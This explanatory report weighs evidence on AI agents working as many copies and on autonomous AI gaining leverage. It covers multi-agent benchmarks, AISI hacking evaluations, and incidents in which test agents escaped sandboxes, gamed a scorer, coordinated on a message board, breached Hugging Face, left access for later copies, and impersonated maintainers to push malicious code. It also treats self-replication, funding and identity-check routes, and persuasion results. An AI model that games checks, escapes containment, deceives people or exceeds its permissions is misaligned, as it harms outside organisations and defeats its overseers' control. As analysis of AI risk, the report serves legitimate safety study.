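The broadest experiment so far suggests that whether agents do better in groups depends on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task set and form of organisation, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some trials, one agent worked alone. In others, several agents worked separately while a program combined their results, or they debated as equals, or they worked under an orchestrator, an agent that divides up a job and checks the results. A hybrid used an orchestrator but also let the workers message each other directly. Every set-up had the same total computing budget, so a group had to share what a single agent had to itself.

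The table shows how the average success of the best and worst forms of group compared with that of one agent.

| Task set | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, an orchestrator could have different agents look at news, company filings and other sources at the same time, and average success rose from 35 to 63 per cent. Groups of agents did badly at planning in Minecraft, because each step depends on the one before. To craft one kind of wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and finished in three turns. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft, although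 only the crafting needed doing.

Checking also mattered. Kim and colleagues estimate from the agents' logs that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and 4.4-fold under an orchestrator. Those figures measure how much extra work coordination failures caused during a run. The share of tasks that ended in failure rose only by a factor of roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

Groups tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent alone succeeded on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. This is weak evidence that an AGI, being more capable, would gain little from working with copies of itself, because the experiment used a fixed budget, whereas every extra copy in Karnofsky's scenario brings its own computation. Kim and colleagues also measured success rather than time, and a group that is no more accurate than one agent may still finish much sooner.

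### Cooperation between copies

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could cooperate as equals, without an orchestrator. It contains 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each task has two features that are compatible but usually require changes to the same parts of the code. Two agents, normally copies of the same model, each took one feature. They worked in separate copies of the code and could message each other, but neither could see the other's code. A program then merged their work and tested both features.

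Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25 per cent of the tasks, about half as often as one agent that built both features alone. Messages made up as much as a fifth of the agents' actions. They reduced conflicts over who edited which lines but did not significantly improve the final result. In one case, two agents agreed on exactly where each would edit but never discussed which values their code should use, so the task failed.

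Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures. In 42 per cent, one agent had explained what it was doing, but the other carried on as if it hadn't. In 32 per cent, an agent failed to do what it had promised, and in 26 per cent the agents communicated badly, for example by leaving questions unanswered. So two copies of the same model can't automatically predict each other's actions. These agents had each seen different things since the task began, and they kept poor track of the differences.

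On 46 of the tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. The design of the main experiment suggests that each extra agent brought another feature. If so, some of this fall would be expected even with perfect coordination, because more features had to work. If each feature had the same independent chance of success as in the pairs, the rates would be about 57 per cent for three agents and 47 per cent for four. The gap between these rates and the actual ones is a better measure than the whole fall of the trouble caused by having more agents work together.

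The experiment also made cooperation harder than it usually is for human programmers, who can normally look at each other's code and mostly work in teams with someone in charge. Khatua and colleagues contrast their agents with human teams but did not give the same tasks to pairs of people. In some successful runs, the agents divided the work clearly or negotiated a plan. Runs that began with a plan had conflicts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the rest. These results make it seem more likely that the models had not learned to cooperate well than that they face a permanent limit.

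Later models seem to lose less when they divide up work. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 agents on 85 programming problems in different set-ups. When the requested changes complemented each other, agents with an orchestrator passed 77 per cent of the tests, compared with 86 per cent in the reference set-up, and used 18 per cent more tokens. When the requests contradicted each other, they passed 58 per cent, compared with 62 per cent, and used 58 per cent more tokens. The tasks differ from those in CooperBench, so the smaller gaps are only weak evidence of progress. Agents that worked in parallel still did poorly on the contradictory requests. Even with a set of correct tests to guide them, they passed only 38 per cent, while the reference set-up with the same tests passed 98 per cent.

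Good organisation can't make up for a weak model. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) compared ten ways of organising agents to build a messaging program from scratch. Claude Opus 4.8 reached the highest score, 97, in 110 minutes for about $654. GPT-5.5 scored 96 in 74 minutes for $138. Qwen3.6-Flash, a smaller model, scored zero under all ten, in one case after four and a half hours. Running many copies can multiply an ability the model already has, but these results give no reason to think it can add a missing one.

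### From many agents to one organisation

Groups of AI agents do better on research with a clear measure of success. In an AI safety project at Anthropic, according to gentic.news, a group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, while two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in a week. The agents ran for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000. Two people normally work about 80 hours a week between them, so the agents had about ten times as long. But a developer could buy those extra hours immediately, which is part of what would let an AGI get things done quickly. The result comes from a company testing its own product, and a single research problem is weak evidence about research in general.

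Far more agents already work at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. That is as many workers as a large corporation has, but people still set the direction, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude worked fully autonomously in none of the areas Anthropic measured. Agents that help with thousands of separate jobs also need far less coordination than the same number sharing one plan.

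Checking also depends on people, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at the company. Anthropic nevertheless describes a future in which firms of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. People in those firms could do at most 1 per cent of the work in the first case and 0.1 per cent in the second, including all their reviewing. Agents would therefore have to do most of the checking, but copies of one model would tend to miss the same mistakes. The port of Bun avoided this problem because its tests didn't depend on any copy's judgement. The assumption that an AGI amounts to one mind already looks wrong where such tests exist, but if only a person can check the work, extra copies mostly add to the backlog awaiting review.

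## Acting through computer networks

Human review slows an agent only when someone has to approve its actions, and many actions on computer networks need no approval. A server will carry out an instruction that comes with the right password at any hour, whether a person or an AI sent it. An agent with an internet connection might therefore gain leverage without first hiring, persuading or waiting for anyone.

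### Granted and taken access

The owner of a system can grant an agent access to it. Sumner's agents could rewrite Bun because he let them edit its code. A company might also give an agent a cloud account, which lets it rent computers and start programs on them, or might connect the agent to the systems that hold customer records and send payments. The agent then has some of the leverage of an employee in the same job as soon as it starts.

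An agent takes access when it enters a system without the owner's permission. It might exploit a software flaw or use someone else's credentials (passwords, and the digital keys that programs use in place of passwords).

People control how quickly an AI is granted access to their systems. A bank may spend years deciding whether to let an AI agent approve loans, and it can withdraw the permission in a moment. An AI that takes access without permission relies on mistakes the owners have already made, such as failing to fix a known flaw or publishing an access key by accident.

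Agents can also use granted access for something its owner never intended. In May 2026, OpenAI was training agents that needed to install software packages, so it gave them a shared login to an internal server that supplied the packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the agents began leaving notes for each other on that server, and the notes grew into a message board. This didn't require exploiting any flaw.

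Even with modest access, an AI agent can learn more than its operators expect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. AISI had taken some countermeasures, but it found that the agent still worked out which organisation was running it and who one of its operators was. The agent also pieced together when the institute had done some of its research.

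### The Slammer worm

A popular program runs on many thousands of computers, and a flaw in it stays on each one until the owner installs a fix. A worm is a program that uses such a flaw to copy itself from one machine to the next without anyone's help. Each infected machine scans for others to infect, so the outbreak grows exponentially while many vulnerable machines remain.

Slammer, also known as Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, among computers that ran Microsoft database software. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore, Paxson and colleagues found that it doubled in size every 8.5 seconds at first. Starting from one machine, that rate gives

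infected machines after t seconds = 2^(t/8.5).

After a minute, the worm would be on about 130 machines. It would reach 75,000 after 16.2 doublings, or two minutes and 18 seconds.

A real outbreak slows down as it runs out of machines to infect. If a is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, a worm that picks its targets at random grows at a rate proportional to a × (1 − a), so once half the machines have it, each copy finds new ones only half as fast. Slammer slowed down even sooner because its copies clogged the networks. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it reached its full scanning rate of more than 55 million attempts per second in about three minutes. It infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all. Many sites began filtering out its traffic within an hour, long after it had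 reached nearly all the machines it could.

Slammer did all this with a program of 376 bytes, about as long as a few sentences of text. It could not learn, plan or change its approach. Its author had made two mistakes in the code that chose random addresses, and it exploited a flaw that Microsoft had already released a patch for. Although the worm contained no instructions to do damage, the traffic it produced led to cancelled flights, disabled some of Bank of America's cash machines, and disrupted emergency-call terminals in Bellevue, Washington.

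One person, or a few, with ordinary means presumably wrote Slammer. The worm shows that one capable person can already affect tens of thousands of machines in minutes, because the speed of a program doesn't depend on how fast its author thinks. It doesn't show that an AGI would be faster than a human. But few people have the skill to find new flaws, and jobs, scruples or fear of prison keep most of them from writing worms. If an AGI had the skill, its operators could run thousands of copies that had it too. This weakens the slow-human model's defense that an AGI would merely join the many people who can already write such programs.

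Slammer also gained very little leverage. Its copies disrupted the machines they reached but could not put them to any other use. An AI could send out small programs that did more, but the AI itself could not travel in the same way. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro fills 1.6 trillion bytes. Over a connection of 100 million bits per second, it would take about 36 hours to arrive, and the receiving machine would need costly chips to run it. (AI developers and institutes test separately whether models can copy themselves to new hardware.)

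### A simulated attack in 32 steps

To take control of a company's network, an intruder usually has to find one weakness after another and adjust to what each reveals. AISI built a test called The Last Ones to see whether AI agents can do this on a simulated corporate network. The test has 32 steps, from a first look around to full control of the network. It covers four sections of the network and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder, and the agent has to end up in a protected database. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

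Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the April results. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the May results, for which the institute tested a newer version of the model. Kimi K3, the most recent model in the table, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

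| Results from | Model | Complete attacks | Average steps (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that Kimi K3 is well below the leading models. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released Kimi K3's parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it without Moonshot's supervision.

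Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. Six successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent, and three with a rate from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the apparent doubling between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be partly luck. The earlier figure for GPT-5.5 was two out of ten. But an attacker doesn't need a high success rate if it can keep trying. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then

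chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 97 per cent if the success rate is 30 per cent, and 65 per cent if it is 10 per cent.

Repeated attempts are much harder on a real network, because a failed one can alert the defenders. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and the agents weren't penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI described the same gaps again in July. The evaluators also gave the agents initial access to the network. AISI says it therefore can't tell whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. The 20 hours refers to how long the task would take a person. AISI measured the agents' attempts in tokens, up to 100 million each, rather than in hours.

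A second simulated network, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. The newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In April, the earlier version got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial systems, so the test didn't measure its skill with them. If a model could do the same against a real, defended plant, it could affect the physical world without first building or buying any machinery. These attempts don't show whether a model could do that, because Cooling Tower was also undefended.

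Models have improved quickly at AISI's shorter hacking exercises. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task a model could complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did so well on the longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, that AISI could hardly measure the models' abilities. The doubling-time estimate uses only six tasks of eight hours or more, and many of the completion times are experts' guesses.

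### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke through the defenses of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers to download. OpenAI had been using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in sandboxes without internet access. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Most of the agents' activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups, and did not intend to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

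The agents got out onto the public internet on 8 July, and by 10 July they had found credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. They ran their first commands on a Hugging Face server on 11 July. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 servers in total, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data.

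Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the AI agents that attacked the company reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face published the disclosure on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were. The company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. OpenAI adds that on 13 July the agents edited a private Hugging Face repository and proposed a change to its code, but the change never went into use.

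OpenAI didn't tell its agents to attack Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated their behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks on 8 July, and some of the tasks were impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but their written reasoning shows they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

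The agents found each other through a new message board on the server that supplied their software. Over the following days, about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board. Nine agents in a random sample of 30 had at some point taken on work that could be traced to the coordinator.

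In CooperBench, Khatua and colleagues found that pairs of agents often failed to cooperate even when they could talk to each other. In this attack, hundreds of agents divided up work without anyone planning it, and METR found that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. The model's training for group work probably helped, and the coordinator reported "too many duplicate efforts". Even so, the attack is strong evidence against treating an AGI as one mind, because copies of a model pursued a shared plan that no person had given them.

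METR's evidence has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyze, too many to read themselves. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the activity.

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from between 9 and 13 July. In its technical timeline, Hugging Face (2026) writes that the agents spent about two and a half days inside its systems and made thousands of small decisions "at machine speed". Over the full period of nearly 108 hours, the recovered actions averaged about 163 an hour. A person entering one command a minute would make 60, so this is the pace of about three people working around the clock. The true rate was higher, because some actions left no recoverable record, and the peaks must have been much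 higher than the average. The comparison still suggests that parallel work and the lack of breaks mattered more than the speed of any single agent, as they did in the port of Bun.

The agents didn't need to get approval from anyone at Hugging Face, earn money, sign a contract or win anyone's trust. The attack therefore shows that an AI can affect the world beyond its developer without going through slow human channels. Most large effects may still depend on those channels, though. The agents reached private data and servers, but they did not turn that access into money, products or influence over people.

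People who have studied the attack disagree about how alarming it was. One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), calls it "a major warning shot" and thinks it may be the last. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. These views are compatible. The agents did little damage because damage would not have helped them with their task. If it had, the same access would have been far more dangerous to Hugging Face.

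### Other tests that reached real targets

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* mentions sandbox breakouts at Anthropic and OpenAI in which agents reached the open internet and acted maliciously there to achieve their objectives.

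AISI had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July, but its agents did not break out of anything, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access to download tools. It was running seven models on two simulated networks and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs. In ten of them, AISI counted 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

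Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from the same run, so unsanctioned behaviour appeared in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, or about 21 and 3 per cent. These figures probably don't apply to other settings. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task by the intended route. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it doesn't yet know whether or when they treated their targets as real. But some agents went beyond the task even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly.

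In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several people, and posed as them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent files to strangers and tried to persuade them to run the contents. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of a file opened it in a protected environment.

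AISI found no evidence of real harm. It stopped the runs within about an hour of the first alert.

At Hugging Face, the agents found technical flaws that let them in without anyone's approval, and they advanced within hours. In the AISI case, the agent needed a person to accept its code, and one refusal stopped it. So the assumption about slow human channels still holds where a careful person must approve each important change. AISI thinks several of the attempts came close to succeeding, because human vigilance stopped them rather than a reliable technical barrier. An AI that could approach thousands of maintainers at once would need only one of them to accept its code carelessly.

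Later tests suggest that newer models still behave this way. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind, on software others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The attacks took place in simulation, so they show what the model will attempt rather than what it could achieve against real defenders.

### Why the agents did not keep control

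All the agents in these incidents ran on computers that their developer or tester provided and could switch off. METR found that the attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model that drove the attack, and Hugging Face had fixed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. The agents had gained administrator control of other people's servers, but METR and OpenAI do not describe them moving the model itself to hardware outside OpenAI's control.

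However, an intrusion can continue from one copy to the next, even if each runs only briefly, because later copies can use the access that earlier ones gained. On 19 July, agents based on another internal OpenAI model found digital keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind. They used these to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems, and then took control of a group of its servers. The next day, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. In AISI's tests, too, one agent left public messages telling others how to reuse its accounts, and later agents followed these instructions.

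The developer's control over the hardware is also less of a safeguard once a model's parameters are public. AISI found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, though that comparison does not show whether open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Someone who runs an open model can remove its filters, give it internet access and leave it running for as long as they like, though they or the agent itself would have to pay for the computers.

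## Getting money, computing power and human help

To keep running without its owner's help, an agent would need other computers and a way to pay for them. Renting a server also usually requires an account, and sometimes proof of identity. If the agent needed something moved, built or signed, it would have to find a person to do it. An AI that is very good at breaking into networks could fail at any of these steps and lose whatever it had gained.

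*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an agent that earns money online, spends it on computing and other services, and copies itself to several cloud providers so that no single shutdown stops it. METR analysed a similar danger, which it called rogue replication, in 2024. Today's agents typically can't do this, because they depend on a human operator for computing power and tools.

A small difference in earnings can decide whether such a cycle grows or dies out. If one copy costs $50 a day to run and earns $60, and starting another costs $300, each copy saves enough in 30 days to start one more. The number of copies would then double every month and reach about a thousand in ten months. If the first copy earned only $45 a day, it would run out of money and stop. An agent's ability to copy itself therefore matters much less until each copy can earn more than it costs to run.

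### Paid remote work

The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI agents can do paid online freelance work. It has 240 real projects, including floor plans, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the total value was $143,991. An agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

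When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gave an earlier figure of 16.1 per cent for Fable 5. The best score rose about sixfold in under a year, but the agents also had better conditions in the later tests. The spending limit per project increased from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent criticised each piece of work until it had no more objections or the money ran out.

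The index also gives a rough idea of whether this work would pay. The average project was worth about $630. If an agent succeeded on 15.8 per cent of projects, regardless of price, and clients paid only for the successes, it would earn about $100 per attempt. Fable 5 would lose money if it spent its full $150 limit each time. Its costs were probably lower, because the Center for AI Safety chose a limit that most projects would not reach.

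An agent would do better if it took only the jobs it was good at. In the first round, successes were concentrated in areas such as sound effects, logos, report writing and data retrieval. The Center for AI Safety found that current models finish some jobs in minutes that would take a person hours, so an agent with a narrow speciality could fill many orders a day. But it would have to know which of its work was good enough to sell, and the Center found that agents tend to overrate their own work. When the Center built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators, the judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the humans did. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model itself was crude.

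The index leaves out work that involves dealing directly with clients, so it doesn't test whether an agent can find customers, negotiate or get paid. Those tasks take up much of a freelancer's time, and a new account with no reviews may get little work even if its owner is very good.

Prices would also fall if many copies offered the same service. Upwork, the marketplace that supplied the projects, reports that earnings per contract for generative AI and creative production fell by 13 per cent in a year, while the number of new contracts grew by 90 per cent. Total spending on this work therefore rose by about 65 per cent, so the market could have absorbed a lot of extra labour that year.

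### A shop run by an AI

Running a business takes some of the skills that the index leaves out. In 2025, Anthropic and a partner company, Andon Labs, put a version of Claude, named Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces part of its instructions, which told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web and talk to customers through the company's messaging system. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

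Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius got better records of its customers and stock, and it had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. But it stayed very small, and at one point revenue for the quarter was $2,649 against a target of $15,000.

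Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and the shop may have become profitable despite the manager. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same weaknesses. Shared weaknesses make copies of a model less reliable as checks on each other, and in this case real money was at stake.

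Claudius remained easy to fool. An employee asked it to agree on a price for a large onion delivery months in advance, and both agents were ready to do so until someone told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. During a vote on what to call the manager, another employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for the name "Big Dawg". Claudius then confused naming the manager with choosing one and announced that an employee, Mihir, had been elected chief executive. Anthropic's staff had to step in.

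People also did a lot of the work. Claudius had no access to a payment system, so a human had to approve every purchase, and people delivered the goods and filled the shelves. Anthropic supplied the premises, the starting money and an office full of curious customers. The experiment is good evidence that an agent with this much help could run a small business at a modest profit. An agent without an owner would lack most of that help, though Anthropic has released much more capable models since.

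### Accounts and identity checks

An AI that earns money needs somewhere to keep it. Banks and many other financial firms have to verify their customers' identities, a process called "know your customer". An AI is not a legal person and has no identity papers, so it can't open a bank account or sign a contract in its own name. It would need a person or company to act for it, a false identity, or a form of money that doesn't depend on a bank.

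Cryptocurrency is the obvious form of money for an AGI, because software can hold and spend it without a bank account. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) uses the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for AI systems that nobody can shut down and that may control a cryptocurrency wallet, social media accounts and other tools. It concludes that the abilities such agents need are already emerging, but that current models can't yet complete the whole process of replicating themselves and struggle with identity checks in particular. A cryptocurrency wallet also doesn't help an AI rent computers from a company that wants to know who is paying.

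Owners are meanwhile giving agents more access to ordinary finance. AISI classified more than 1,000 publicly listed finance tools for AI agents by how much the agent could do unaided. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let agents carry out transactions such as transferring assets, rather than only read and analyse data. AISI did not check whether the tools worked as advertised. An agent that uses such a tool works through an account its owner has already opened, so it faces no identity check of its own and can use the owner's money for as long as the owner allows.

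An AGI could steal instead of earning at some of these steps. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's servers for days without paying. But stolen computing power lasts only until the owner notices, which becomes more likely the more of it a large model uses.

### Tests of self-replication

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* tests the separate skills an agent would need to spread without human help. It groups them into four stages: obtaining a copy of the agent's own parameters, getting money or computing power, starting working copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running while people try to regain control. The tests take place in a sandbox and use imitations of outside services such as cloud providers wherever possible.

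In the first half of 2025, the AI Security Institute tested seven models on 20 families of tasks. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the families, and on nine when the tasks were at their hardest. This standard is lenient, because an agent that succeeds on only 7 per cent of independent attempts has about an even chance of at least one success in ten. The models were good at renting suitable servers and handling cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They failed the identity check completely, but the institute expected later models to do much better because image generation had improved.

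AISI later reported results over time for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 per cent. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to start copies on new machines and keep control of them. The institute warned that the tasks are simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing.

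Even high scores on the separate stages can add up to a low chance of completing them all. If each of the four stages had a 60 per cent chance of success and the agent had one try at each, it would complete the whole chain

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 13 per cent

of the time. Free retries would raise this a great deal. An agent can try again if a cloud provider turns down its payment, but a failed attempt to take its own parameters might lead its developer to shut it down.

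The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly judged in February that current systems could not combine the necessary abilities over long periods in the real world. The attack on Hugging Face has since weakened that judgement, because agents worked together for days inside a real company's network. But they never had to move the model, pay for its hardware or protect that hardware from a shutdown.

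*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) goes further on copying, with an experiment involving a chain of copies on machines in different parts of the world. Surviving is harder than copying, and evidence on the whole process is still limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review, rates a study by Pan and colleagues as weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously and one by Black and colleagues as weak evidence that they can't. Neither study tested whether an agent could keep itself running without human help through a realistic series of obstacles, such as acquiring resources, avoiding detection and adding computing power.

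Someone who wanted to release a self-copying agent could remove several of these obstacles by giving it the parameters of an open model, a rented server and some money. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* treats this as a separate danger from an agent that escapes by itself, and warns that people with few resources may soon be able to do it. The person could also pass the identity check for the agent, so the check would do little to stop it at the start.

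### Persuading people

An agent that can't pass an identity check or carry a box might persuade a person to do it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

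The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies for debate and researched them for about eight paid hours. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control conversations, and how much further the AI models moved it.

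| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching did not significantly improve their results.

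Speed explains much of the AI's lead. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to replies of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted one. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The slow-human model's assumption that an AI works at human pace clearly fails for persuasion.

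The fourth experiment used real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control conversations, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. At the AI's rate, raising a million pounds would take about 4.7 million conversations. People might give more if they had more than £1, or less if the money did not feel like a windfall.

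The AI's effect on opinions had mostly worn off by September 2026, five to ten months after the first three experiments, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Hackenburg and colleagues note that they paid their participants, and that it is hard to get people elsewhere to chat with a stranger for 14 minutes. Many platforms require users to verify their identity, so an AI might never reach the people it was trying to persuade.

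A brief change of mind can still be enough if the person acts at once. But changing a policy opinion or making a small donation is a much smaller commitment than helping an unknown AI, especially if the help is illegal. In July, Mythos 5 tried to get an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused.

An AI could make up for frequent refusals by asking more people. Suppose one person in 10,000 would agree to help after a 14-minute conversation. A human recruiter would need about 2,300 hours, more than a working year, for 10,000 conversations. An AI holding 1,000 conversations at once would need less than two and a half hours. But it would have to find 10,000 people willing to listen, and any of the 9,999 who refused could report it.

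### Hiring people and recruiting allies

Paying people is simpler than converting them, and a worker who gets a normal wage for a normal errand may not care who ordered it. Few cases of agents hiring people by themselves have been documented. In Anthropic's shop, an employee told Claudius that people were stealing from the fridge. Claudius asked the employee to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour. That is well below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. It backed off when another employee pointed this out. An employer also has to pay on time, follow employment law and sign contracts, so an agent that wanted regular staff would need a company or a person to act as the employer.

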